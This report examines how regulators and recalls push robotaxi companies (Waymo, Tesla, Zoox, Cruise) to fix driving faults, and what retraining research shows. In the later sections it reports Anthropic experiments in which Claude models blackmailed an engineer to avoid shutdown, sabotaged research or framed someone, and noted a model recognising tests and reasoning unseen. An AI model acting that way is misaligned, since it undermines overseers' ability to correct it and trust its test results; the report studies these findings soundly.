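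The new rules would also let the DMV bring Waymo back gradually. The agency could first allow a small number of driverless cars on freeways, perhaps only during the day, and raise the cap as they pass more closures without a mistake. This would keep the expected number of entries into closures low while evidence built up. Pony.ai's return with a safety driver was a crude version of this approach.

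### What the orders did to the software

Pony.ai fixed its bug before losing its permit could have had much effect. Cruise filed its recall two weeks after the suspension, but it was also responding to a pedestrian's serious injury and a federal investigation. Waymo's June update came during a voluntary pause. In each case the incident alone gave engineers a reason to act, so these cases don't show how much a permit order adds.

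The orders probably had more effect on what the companies did while they waited. A company whose cars are still earning fares on freeways can install a partial fix and see what happens, which is roughly what Waymo did on November 6. Once the DMV had banned the cars, a partial fix could only prolong the ban. This is still a prediction, which would be supported if Waymo returns with a remedy and its cars stay out of closures for longer than they did after June.

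### The safety cost of removing cars

If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers do, taking them off the road may lead to more injuries, because many passengers will ride with a human driver instead.

Waymo's own figures make this a serious objection. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers would have over the same distance. Federal crash data look less favorable: the California State Assembly paper cites 218 injury crashes and two deaths that automated-vehicle companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021. Of the injury crashes, 183 caused only minor injuries and seven caused serious ones. These counts cover several companies, don't assign blame and have no human benchmark, so they can't confirm or refute Waymo's percentages.

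If Waymo is right, suspending its entire fleet for four weeks would lead to about 33 more injury crashes and, on average, at most 0.1 more deaths. These estimates assume that every passenger switches to a human driver. They also use invented round numbers: an average trip of 5 miles, and human drivers who have four injury crashes per million miles and one death per 100 million. At half a million trips a week, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in four weeks. Human drivers would have about 40 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars about seven. The upper limit on deaths assumes that Waymo's cars never kill anyone. It would rise to about 1.3 for a year-long suspension, and to 13 if the fleet were also ten times the size.

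The suspension is justified only if it prevents at least as much harm as it causes. At the autumn rate of 11 entries in 40 days, Waymo's cars would enter about eight closures in four weeks. If one entry in 100 killed a worker, preventing all eight would avert 0.08 deaths, slightly fewer than the full suspension might cause. On the same assumptions, a freeway ban would also prevent all eight entries, but would cause only about 0.01 deaths if it moved a tenth of the miles to human drivers.

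The one-in-100 figure is a guess, and the result depends on it. None of the 13 spring entries led to a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, and neither did any of the autumn ones. But two dozen entries are too few to rule out a collision rate as high as about 12% per entry.

The freeway ban could add some risk, even with the same software driving, because some Waymo trips will move to surface streets instead of to human drivers. Those trips take longer and pass more pedestrians, cyclists and junctions, and freeways generally have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. Waymo's overall safety record can't show how well its cars handle freeways. The company opened freeway trips to passengers in Los Angeles only in November 2025, and most of the miles behind its figures were presumably on city streets.

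People who work on closed roads might object to the whole calculation. They gain little from safer taxi rides, and they rely on traffic staying outside the cones. A regulator may reasonably give their protection more weight than a count of lives would.

The argument from safety also depends on trusting the company's data. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits after concluding that the company was misrepresenting how safe its technology was. A regulator in that position cannot reliably estimate how many injuries a suspension would cause, and the company has made it harder to argue for leniency.

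## Recalls and software updates prompted by regulators

A recall requires the company to correct the fault free of charge, while a permit order takes cars off the road and leaves the company to work out a correction. When the fault is in software, companies have often corrected it before filing the recall.

### What counts as a safety defect

Federal law treats a flaw in a vehicle's design, construction or performance as a safety defect if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. This applies even if the vehicle meets all federal standards and no one has been hurt.

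A recall can cover software that works as its designers intended. In October 2020 Tesla added a "rolling stop" feature to Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. The feature let a car pass an all-way stop sign at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), it worked only if the driver's settings allowed it, visibility was good, every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do much the same at empty junctions. Tesla knew of no resulting collisions, but it recalled 53,822 cars.

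The word "unreasonable" leaves room for argument about how often a fault occurs and how much harm it could do. NHTSA also investigated a Tesla feature that moves a car by remote control, but did not seek a recall. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency considered the incidents too rare and too minor to justify further action. Tesla had already released updates to improve how the cars detected obstacles, blocked cameras and moving objects such as gates. A company can therefore make similar software changes with or without a recall.

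### Recalls under pressure and recalls by order

NHTSA opens investigations after complaints from owners, crash reports that companies must file, or news stories. Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes a petition that the agency received on September 23, 2026, with three social media videos as evidence. NHTSA has 120 days, or until about January 21, 2027, to grant or deny it.

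An NHTSA investigation starts as a preliminary evaluation, which the agency can upgrade to an engineering analysis. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this upgrade as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. If the company then refuses to recall the product, NHTSA can issue an initial decision that a defect exists, hear the company's objections, and order a recall. The company can end this process at any stage by filing a recall itself.

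NHTSA rarely orders recalls, and it ordered none in the cases described here. Companies usually file first and call the recall voluntary. Tesla called its rolling-stop recall voluntary, but Consumer Reports noted that the company acted the day after its second meeting with NHTSA about the feature. Fortune (2023) reported that regulators had "pressured" Tesla into a larger FSD recall a year later.

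The pressure is clearest in the first recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In April 2024, two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test cars whose software had braked unnecessarily hard. NHTSA opened an investigation on May 10. Zoox updated its test cars in July and its driverless robotaxis in November. Meanwhile, it argued to NHTSA that neither braking problem was a defect, because the events were unlikely and not severe. NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. In March 2025, four months after it had finished updating its cars, Zoox filed a recall "in light of NHTSA's position".

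Zoox needed much less persuasion for its next recall. It filed on May 1, 2025, about three weeks after one of its robotaxis had a collision that injured nobody, and no known NHTSA investigation prompted the recall. The company may have learned from the earlier dispute what the agency would insist on.

### Why companies file after the fix

A company has five working days to file after it decides that a defect exists. Tesla made its decision about rolling stops on January 20, 2022, and filed on January 27, the last day allowed. The law lets a company correct its software before making that decision, and requiring it to wait would be dangerous. Engineers can often update a fleet while a safety committee is still deciding whether the old behavior was a defect. Waymo's recalls over school buses and police hand signals also came after the cars had new software.

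Even a late filing creates a public record. The main document is the Part 573 report, named after the federal regulation that requires it. It covers the number of vehicles, the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. No such report exists for Tesla's remote-driving feature, so outsiders know less about what the company changed.

Filing also makes the company legally responsible for fixing the defect. If NHTSA doubts that the fix worked, it can open a recall query, ask for data and run its own tests, which may lead to a second recall or an order to do more. The company's duty to fix the defect is especially useful for software, since a later release can bring back an old fault. In the rolling-stop filing, Tesla committed to keeping the feature disabled in all later releases.

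Other parts of recall law have less effect on robotaxi fleets. For example, a company that has reported a defect cannot sell an affected vehicle until it fixes the defect, as NHTSA reminded Zoox in 2025. But Zoox has never offered its cars for sale, and Waymo owns all the cars in its recalls.

Companies must also report each quarter how many vehicles have received the remedy. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars in its Autopilot recall, or 98.8%, as having received it. This shows only that the cars have the new software version, whereas the same rate for a faulty brake part would be good evidence that most of the danger had gone.

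### Tesla's stop signs and driver warnings

Tesla's remedy for rolling stops was to disable the feature that allowed them, a rule that engineers had written with explicit conditions. The company expected to begin sending out the software update in early February 2022.

A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD because the software could behave unsafely around intersections and did not always follow speed limits. Fortune's examples from the recall notice include failing to come to a complete stop. Tesla acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* that some maneuvers "could potentially infringe upon local traffic laws or customs", but it entered the cause as "NR", for not reported, so it is unclear whether these incomplete stops were related to the old feature. Disabling an explicitly programmed feature removes only one possible cause of a behavior. A model trained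 on human driving could also learn to roll through stop signs, because people do it.

The December 2023 recall of Tesla's Autopilot was more about the driver than about how the software drives. Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver has to keep paying attention. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla reported after discussions with the agency that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy changed how drivers engage the system and how it keeps them attentive.

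NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024 to assess whether Tesla's Autopilot update was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. With about two million cars on the road, that number alone can't show whether crashes had become less frequent. The agency's own test is more damaging to Tesla, because with the camera obscured, testers could not find any difference in when the old and new software began warning drivers. F&I and Showroom's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024) adds that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could later reverse it. A car could therefore count as remedied in Tesla's quarterly figures even if its driver had turned part of the remedy off. There is no known public decision on whether the remedy was adequate.

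NHTSA later opened an investigation into FSD's own driving, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It began on October 7, 2025, and involves an estimated 2.88 million cars and violations such as driving through red lights. In December, the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), about how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. Electrek reported in March 2026 that the investigation covered 58 incidents and was still open. There is no known recall or upgrade to an engineering analysis since then.

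In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, which it upgraded to an engineering analysis 17 months later. At the same pace, the traffic-violation case would reach that stage around March 2027. Tesla can release many versions of FSD before then, so NHTSA may end up with detailed findings about software that few cars still use. But if violations continue through several releases, Tesla will find it harder to argue that it has already solved the problem.

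### Floods in San Antonio and Atlanta

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for floodwater but drove in anyway, and the water swept it into a creek. Waymo set interim limits through weather-related controls and map changes, and later recalled 3,791 cars. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo left the field for the cause blank and wrote that it was still developing a final remedy. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dated May 11.

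The interim limits failed nine days later, on May 20, when more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour and a Waymo car drove into a flooded road. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that the National Weather Service had not yet issued a flash-flood alert. Waymo relied partly on those alerts, and The Next Web pointed out that its weather monitoring therefore had no trigger.

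A passenger named Knudsen told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her Waymo taxi got stuck in water three times on one trip. The first time, it tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church parking lot. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. The San Antonio car had slowed down, so Knudsen's car may have had a different problem, such as failing to recognize the water or judge its depth. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Waymo said that only one car in the city needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were delayed.

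These limits could work only if Waymo knew in advance where and when a road might flood. The newspaper asked how a car would respond to a burst water main, which no weather forecast can predict, and Waymo did not answer.

Waymo imposed a much broader limit by suspending service in Atlanta and several Texas cities. It resumed service in Atlanta later that month and said it was working on further software updates for flooded roads. No amended filing with a final remedy is publicly known.

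### Zoox's pauses and updates

Zoox has filed at least four more recalls since the one over hard braking. Two of them came after collisions, and in both cases the company stopped all driverless operation while it investigated.

In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a car that had crept out of a driveway and stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would keep going. The problem could occur only above 40 miles per hour, so Zoox reopened its slower routes after two days. By nine days after the crash, it had updated all of its cars under a recall covering 270 units.

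In May, an electric scooter rider in San Francisco hit a stopped Zoox car and fell beside it. The car then started to move, though it did not touch the rider. Cruise's dragging crash had already shown the danger of moving after a collision. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covers 270 units, explains that the software could lose track of a person lying right next to the car. Zoox deployed its update after 13 days and then resumed driverless service.

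The third recall was for a fault that had caused no collisions. Between August and early December 2025, Zoox found 62 cases in which its cars had unnecessarily crossed a lane line at or near an intersection. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), for 332 units, lists several causes: the software mislabeled double-parked vehicles, changed routes unexpectedly, and made poor attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. An update on November 7 addressed "a portion" of the events. Zoox released a second update on December 19, nearly four months after the first known case.

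Zoox did not report any pause during those four months. The nine- and 13-day fixes were faster, as one would expect if lost service pushes companies to act quickly. But the lane crossings had several causes, which would have taken longer to diagnose anyway, and they were less urgent than a collision.

The most recent of these recalls, in July 2026, covered 105 robotaxis, one of which had driven into heavy smoke at a fire scene without cones. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the company first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires, then released software that better detects and responds to smoke.

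Zoox told NHTSA that the hard-braking problem had not recurred, and the agency closed that case after reviewing the company's data, which included records of hard braking above certain thresholds, whether or not it led to a crash. These records are better evidence than a count of collisions, because collisions in such a small fleet would be too rare to show much. The other four cases also have no known recurrences after the final update.

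### How companies changed their software

The table covers the remedies described so far, including a few that companies made without a recall. "Likely" means a company reported better recognition or detection, which usually depends on a trained model. "Unclear" means the public description is too vague to classify the change.

| Case | Reported remedy | Kind of change | Did the company retrain a model? | Same kind of problem afterwards |
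|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, false location error, 2021 | Corrected code | Rule change | No | No later driverless service in California |
| Cruise, dragging crash, 2023 | Car stays still after a similar collision | Probably a rule change | Not stated | No later driverless service in California |
| Cruise, hard braking, 2024 | Software update | Unclear | Not stated | No later driverless service in California |
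| Waymo, towed truck, 2024 | Software update | Unclear | Not stated | None known |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Hard road edges on map, software update | Map update, rest unclear | Not stated | None known |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Staying still ranks above avoiding obstruction; other changes | Probably a rule change, rest unclear | Not stated | Yes |
| Waymo, floods, 2026 | Weather controls and map changes; final remedy pending | Tighter limits, map update | No (interim remedy) | Yes |
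| Waymo, construction zones, June 2026 | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed, more remote help | Rule change, remote procedure, possibly retraining | Not stated, likely | Yes |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | No freeway trips; final remedy pending | Tighter limits | No (interim remedy) | Cars still off freeways |
| Waymo, police hand signals, November 2026 | Software update | Unclear | Not stated | Too early to tell |
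| Tesla, rolling stops, 2022 | Feature disabled | Rule change | No | Incomplete stops in the 2023 recall |
| Tesla, FSD at intersections, 2023 | Software update | Unclear | Not stated | Traffic violations under investigation |
| Tesla, Autopilot, 2023 | Changes to driver controls and warnings | Probably a rule change | Not stated | At least 20 crashes after the update |
| Tesla, remote driving, no recall | Better detection of obstacles and blocked cameras | Possibly retraining | Not stated, likely | None known |
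| Zoox, hard braking, 2025 | Interim measures, software update | Unclear | Not stated | None, according to Zoox |
| Zoox, wrong prediction, 2025 | Slower routes only, then software update | Tighter limits, then unclear | Not stated | None known |
| Zoox, person beside car, 2025 | Full pause, then software update | Tighter limits, then unclear | Not stated | None known |
| Zoox, lane crossings, 2025 | Two software updates | Unclear | Not stated | First update fixed only part |
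| Zoox, heavy smoke, 2026 | Avoid fire scenes, then better smoke detection | Tighter limits, possibly retraining | Not stated, likely | None known |

There is no known public statement that a company retrained a model in any of these 19 cases. Two of the remedies were plainly changes to written code, and two were interim limits. Outsiders can't tell whether the other 15 involved retraining.

Some of those 15 probably involved retraining, which would be the natural way to teach Zoox's software to recognize smoke or to stop it from mislabeling double-parked vehicles. The Las Vegas case is less clear. Zoox blamed a prediction, which is the kind of output a trained model produces, but it had confirmed the cause and written an update three days after the crash. That left little time to gather data, retrain a large model and check the result, so engineers may have added a rule that made the car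 more cautious when another vehicle was creeping forward, or they may have done a small amount of extra training.

The table can't show which kind of change works best. The clearest recurrences all happened in fleets of more than 3,000 vehicles, which encounter more hazards and attract more attention than Zoox's fleet of a few hundred. Zoox knew of only one smoke incident in about 12 weeks of driving with the affected software. If that was the normal rate, there would be about a 37% chance of no incidents in the next 12 weeks even without a fix.

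The Part 573 form is part of the reason so little is known about retraining. It dates from a time when recalls meant replacing parts, and it has a field for how the "remedy component" differs from the recalled one. A manufacturer could fill this in precisely for a redesigned brake hose. In the Las Vegas case, Zoox wrote that the remedy "included a software update to address the issue identified above". Waymo gave more detail about construction zones, but "improve the recognition" could describe a retrained model, a new sensor setting or a written rule about cones.

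NHTSA may know more than the public does, because it met Zoox repeatedly about hard braking and has sent Waymo and Tesla long lists of questions whose answers are partly confidential. But neither the public filings nor the agency's published reasons for closing the Zoox case show that it asked whether a model had changed.

Knowing whether a company disabled a hand-coded feature or retrained a model would help NHTSA decide what to test. After a company disables a feature, testers can check that it is off and that nothing else depended on it, but a retrained model needs much broader tests. If a violation recurs, NHTSA also needs to know whether retraining failed or the company never tried it.

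## Experiments on correcting a behavior by retraining

No driverless-car company is known to have published how often its cars committed a particular violation before and after it retrained a model. Better evidence comes from researchers who trained driving models on recorded failures and tested them in simulation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has also measured what happens when it tries to train a specific kind of misbehavior out of a model.

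### From a road event to a new release

Waymo's process begins when its Critic, the model that scans driving logs, flags poor driving. Waymo says it then generates a better way to handle the same scene and adds it to the training data. The retrained model drives through the scene in a simulator, the Critic checks the result, and the new version must pass a safety review before it goes out to the fleet. Waymo also trains the driving model in the simulator through reinforcement learning, with rewards for good actions and penalties for bad ones.

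The log of a car with no driver records only what the car did wrong, so someone has to supply the better behavior. When a person takes over a test car, the log also records their correction, though it may be a poor one.

Waymo trains models that are too big to run in a car, then trains smaller ones to reproduce their behavior. A correction to the large models has to carry over to the smaller ones, so testing only the large models wouldn't be enough.

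Engineers also need variants of the scene, or the model may learn to handle only the original. Waymo can change the weather, the time of day and the other road users in a recorded scene. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) shows a simulation that starts with a real wrong-way vehicle and continues with generated camera and lidar images. For a school-bus violation, engineers might vary the angle of the bus, the pattern of its lights and the moment a child steps out. TTNews reports that Wayve has announced a model for generating driving data and that Tesla has said it built a similar simulator.

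Simulated variants can understate danger. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that recorded driving consists almost entirely of encounters that ended safely. A simulator trained on these recordings may too often show the pedestrian stepping back or the other driver braking in time, which would let a poor fix pass its test.

Waymo has measured the crash record of its whole service, but that record can't show what retraining contributed. The company says the cycle corrects the behavior the Critic flags, but gives no rates for any single fault to support this. The driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model, so the Critic is more likely to share the driving model's mistakes.

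### What driving models learn from failures

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 recordings of people taking over from a driving model in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. They trained the model to imitate the recorded driving, including the human corrections. Its success rate in simulated scenes reconstructed from real driving rose from 70.87% to 75.30%.

The gain was small partly because human corrections are flawed training examples. Drivers often take over late, when the car is already heading for trouble, so a model that copies them learns to swerve late. Drivers also sometimes take over when the car's plan was fine.

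Ren and colleagues therefore made versions of each correction that started earlier, in steps of half a second. They added variations on the model's own plans and trained a second model to score all the candidates. They changed the training data only in the six seconds before a takeover, where they replaced the recorded path with the best candidate if it scored clearly higher. With this method, success rose to 81.60%.

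Plain imitation removed about 15% of the failures and the refined method about 37%, so nearly two thirds remained even with the refined method. The study is also better evidence about driving skill than about obeying traffic law, because navigation, lane changes and obstacle avoidance accounted for 91.6% of the takeovers. Traffic signals, braking and other problems together made up the rest.

A police department is unlikely to send a company 11,162 citations for one fault, so it matters whether a few cases are enough to correct it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DRARL* using takeovers from robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. In a simulator, they rebuilt 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across an intersection and 100 in which an overtaking vehicle cuts in front of the car. They trained a driving model on at most about five cases of each kind, then tested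 it on the full set.

| Training method | Event | Passed | Collided | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded case | Rushing pedestrian or cyclist | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Replay of the recorded case | Vehicle cutting in | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Variants built around a randomly chosen moment | Rushing pedestrian or cyclist | 49% | 12% | 39% |
| Variants built around a randomly chosen moment | Vehicle cutting in | 50% | 35% | 15% |
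| Variants built around the identified cause | Rushing pedestrian or cyclist | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Variants built around the identified cause | Vehicle cutting in | 81% | 6% | 13% |

In a replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so the model can learn to dodge one particular cyclist on one particular path. The most successful method first looked for the cause by searching the recording for the moment when somebody did something extremely unlikely given the model's past experience, such as a pedestrian speeding up instead of giving way. It then generated many versions of what might happen around that moment.

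When Zhou and colleagues built the variants from the moment the driver took over, training barely improved the model, because the mistake had started earlier. Training on citations has the same problem, because an officer or a bus camera records when the car passed the bus. In the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall, the error came earlier, when the software determined that the waiting car was in the way. Training examples that began with the car already moving would have left out that error.

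The result is encouraging because it suggests that a small number of reports may be enough to correct a behavior, but it comes from a simulator. The model received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, without having to find them in camera images. The result doesn't show that five citations could correct a commercial driving system that sometimes fails to recognize a school bus.

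Training on failures can also help in situations the model has not met. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, let a driving model get into dangerous situations in simulation, then had an expert take over near the last moment when a crash was still avoidable. They added the expert's recoveries to the training data. On Fail2Drive, a set of unfamiliar situations, the model's success rate rose from 55% to 66%, so it failed about a quarter less often.

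*TakeAD* (2025) describes a similar method that repeats the training over several rounds. Its expert is a program with perfect knowledge of the simulated scene. On a real street, engineers have to work out what the car should have done, which can be difficult when a bus has stopped across a driveway with its signals out of view.

### Fewer violations from a more timid car

A model can commit fewer violations just because it moves less. In the pedestrian and cyclist cases, training around a random moment produced a collision rate of 12%, compared with 45% for replay, but the car got stuck in 39% of the cases. The collision rate alone would therefore make the method look more successful than it was. Even with the best method, the car got stuck in 18% of the cases.

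*OnCue* (2026) reports a similar drawback when no hazard is present. The experiment compared planners, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, after two kinds of further training. One kind used only ordinary driving logs, and the other used an equal mix of logs and generated scenes in which a road user emerges from a hidden position. With nothing in the way, one planner covered 52.9 meters in eight seconds after the ordinary training but 41.3 meters after the mixed training, a drop of 22%. For a second planner, the distance fell from 52.2 to 38.1 meters, a drop of 27%.

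Some of that caution may be worthwhile, since a driver who can't see behind a parked van should slow down. But a fleet that travels a quarter slower everywhere would lose riders and hold up traffic. A company that retrains its cars to stop for school buses should therefore measure both how often they pass a loading bus and how often they stop for a bus that isn't loading, since citations provide information only about the illegal passes.

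### Training a language model on cases like the test

Language models allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can put the same model through thousands of written scenarios and then look for misbehavior in scenarios very different from those used in training. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this. On its three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

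Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 nearly identical scenarios in which the AI behaved correctly, but misbehavior fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of training text lowered it to about 1%.

Direct training worked on the tests themselves once the examples were good enough, but it did not improve the results of a separate automated audit for a wider range of misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

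Training on a different set of examples generalized better. In these, a person facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the AI answered carefully but was not in the dilemma itself and took no action. This training matched the best result on the tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehavior.

The topic alone did not produce that improvement. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite the answer in each example to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases, hardly better than with no extra training. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus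 on blackmail.

One possible explanation is that a set of correct examples can teach more than one lesson. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same training on how to behave. The models ended up with different values. Similarly, a driving model that sees many cars waiting behind school buses might learn to wait for children, for flashing lights or for anything large and yellow. All three lessons fit the examples, but waiting for flashing lights would not have helped in Atlanta, where Waymo said the bus's signals were out of view.

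A driving model may not be able to learn from written reasons as Claude did. The nearest equivalent is probably to train it on varied scenes that share a hazard, such as children getting out of buses, vans and parked cars. No known experiment has tested whether this corrects school-bus violations better than training on school buses alone.

Kutasov and colleagues do consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as one known trick for getting around a model's safeguards. Passing an extended stop arm is a fairly narrow problem, so their results are less discouraging for traffic violations than they first appear. The results matter more when a violation is one symptom of a general fault, such as misjudging what other road users intend.

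### How far corrections carry, and how long they last

Seven months after the advice experiment, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. A correction can carry over to new situations, as it did in the advice experiment, but developers can't count on it.

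Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had more success by using several tests at once. They used AI agents to devise training methods for ten kinds of failure, including flattery, deception and invented facts, mostly in small language models. For each failure, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five tests. In all ten cases, the best method also raised its score on a test the agents had never seen. When the agents worked toward only one test, the improvement did not extend to the unseen test.

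Chen and colleagues combined the scores in a way that made it hard for a method to score well by improving on only one test. For each test, they calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the training had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n results. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

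There is less evidence on whether corrections last once a company trains the model further. Kutasov and colleagues gave some corrected models another round of reinforcement learning, and the improvement remained. But that round rewarded harmless behavior, so it was unlikely to bring back the old behavior. A harder test would be months of training on an unrelated goal, such as writing better code or driving faster routes.

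Retraining can also suppress a behavior without removing the knowledge behind it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Anthropic describes a way to confine knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses to particular modules of a language model, which the developer can switch off. Developers have to plan for this before they first train the model, so it can't serve as a quick response to a sanction. The method is also better suited to removing knowledge than to correcting habits. If a driverless car behaves wrongly around buses, the fault is in how it uses its knowledge of buses, and it still needs all of that knowledge.

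### Retraining compared with rules and filters

An output filter is a separate check that blocks some of a system's outputs without changing the model. For example, Waymo's onboard layer can reject a path that the driving model proposes.

| | Retraining | Rule change | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often slowest, because it needs data and broad tests | Fast once engineers know the cause | Fast if a suitable filter already exists |
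| Side effects | Can appear in unrelated behavior | Mostly where the rule applies | Blocks some acceptable actions |
| Unseen cases | May improve, but not reliably | Covers only what the rule describes | Covers whatever the filter can recognize |
| Ease of checking | Hard, needs many varied scenes | Easier, engineers can read the rule and test its limits | Fairly easy, testers can count what it blocks and misses |

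Retraining can be quick. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study had about 30 minutes on one processor for each attempt, though their models were small. A company would probably spend more time finding the cause, collecting examples and testing the result. Engineers can limit the side effects by retraining only part of a system. Ren and colleagues adjusted only the parts that propose and select the car's path. Changing those parts would not help a car that fails to see the stop arm.

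A filter that blocks the car from passing a school bus with its stop arm extended would work regardless of why the model proposed it, as long as the car detects the arm. The car also needs a safe alternative. A chatbot can usually refuse a request, but a car traveling at 40 miles per hour must still be controlled, and braking hard may cause a different accident.

Waymo has reason to keep such a check even after successful retraining. Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". A sensible response would be to immediately limit where the cars drive, add a rule or filter within days, and retrain while both measures are in place.

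However, a good filter hides whether the retraining worked. If it blocks every illegal path, violations on the road fall to zero even when the model proposes as many illegal paths as before. The company could check by counting how often the filter intervenes per stopped bus. If that rate falls after retraining, the model has improved. Otherwise, the filter alone is preventing violations, and they would return if the company removed it.

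### When the test becomes the target

Suppose a regulator bans a fleet from freeways until its cars can handle 50 published scenes of closed lanes. The company's engineers will work on those 50 scenes. Even if they act honestly, they could end up with a model that passes all 50 but still drives into a closed lane in a scene that wasn't on the list.

Kutasov and colleagues also noted that training on cases like the test makes the test less useful, because a low score may no longer mean that the wider problem has gone. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping some scenes secret and replacing them after each attempt. It could also include scenes where the right response is to keep driving, so that a car can't pass by stopping for everything.

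Another difficulty is that language models can sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, discusses tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior. The model had recognized that it was being tested, so its perfect score was weaker evidence of how it would behave with real users. Developers have often looked for signs of such recognition in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey warns that this method is becoming less reliable because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

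The same problem affects evidence gathered after a sanction. If a model behaves well only when a situation looks like a test, a better score may mean that it has corrected the behavior or that it has become better at spotting tests. Records from actual use help show which is true, so changes in general-purpose models after real incidents deserve separate attention.

There is no comparable evidence that driving models recognize tests, but they can still perform differently during them for simpler reasons. Generated camera images may lack details that confuse the car on a real street, and no children ran toward the parked buses in Austin's data-collection session.

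### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a company has retrained its model and a regulator wants 95% confidence that the cars now illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses. The 3/r shortcut used earlier for freeway closures gives 3,000 encounters without a violation. The exact figure comes from setting 0.999^n equal to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The shortcut works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for a small rate r, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r.

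One violation makes the test longer but does not have to end it. The company would need about 4,740 encounters in total to support the same claim with one violation, and about 6,300 with two. The regulator should set these numbers in advance so that the company can't keep extending the test until the results happen to look good.

Requiring no violations in 2,995 encounters can also fail a model that meets the limit. A model with a true violation rate of one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Companies therefore have good reason to aim well below the limit, and regulators shouldn't treat one failed test as proof that retraining achieved nothing.

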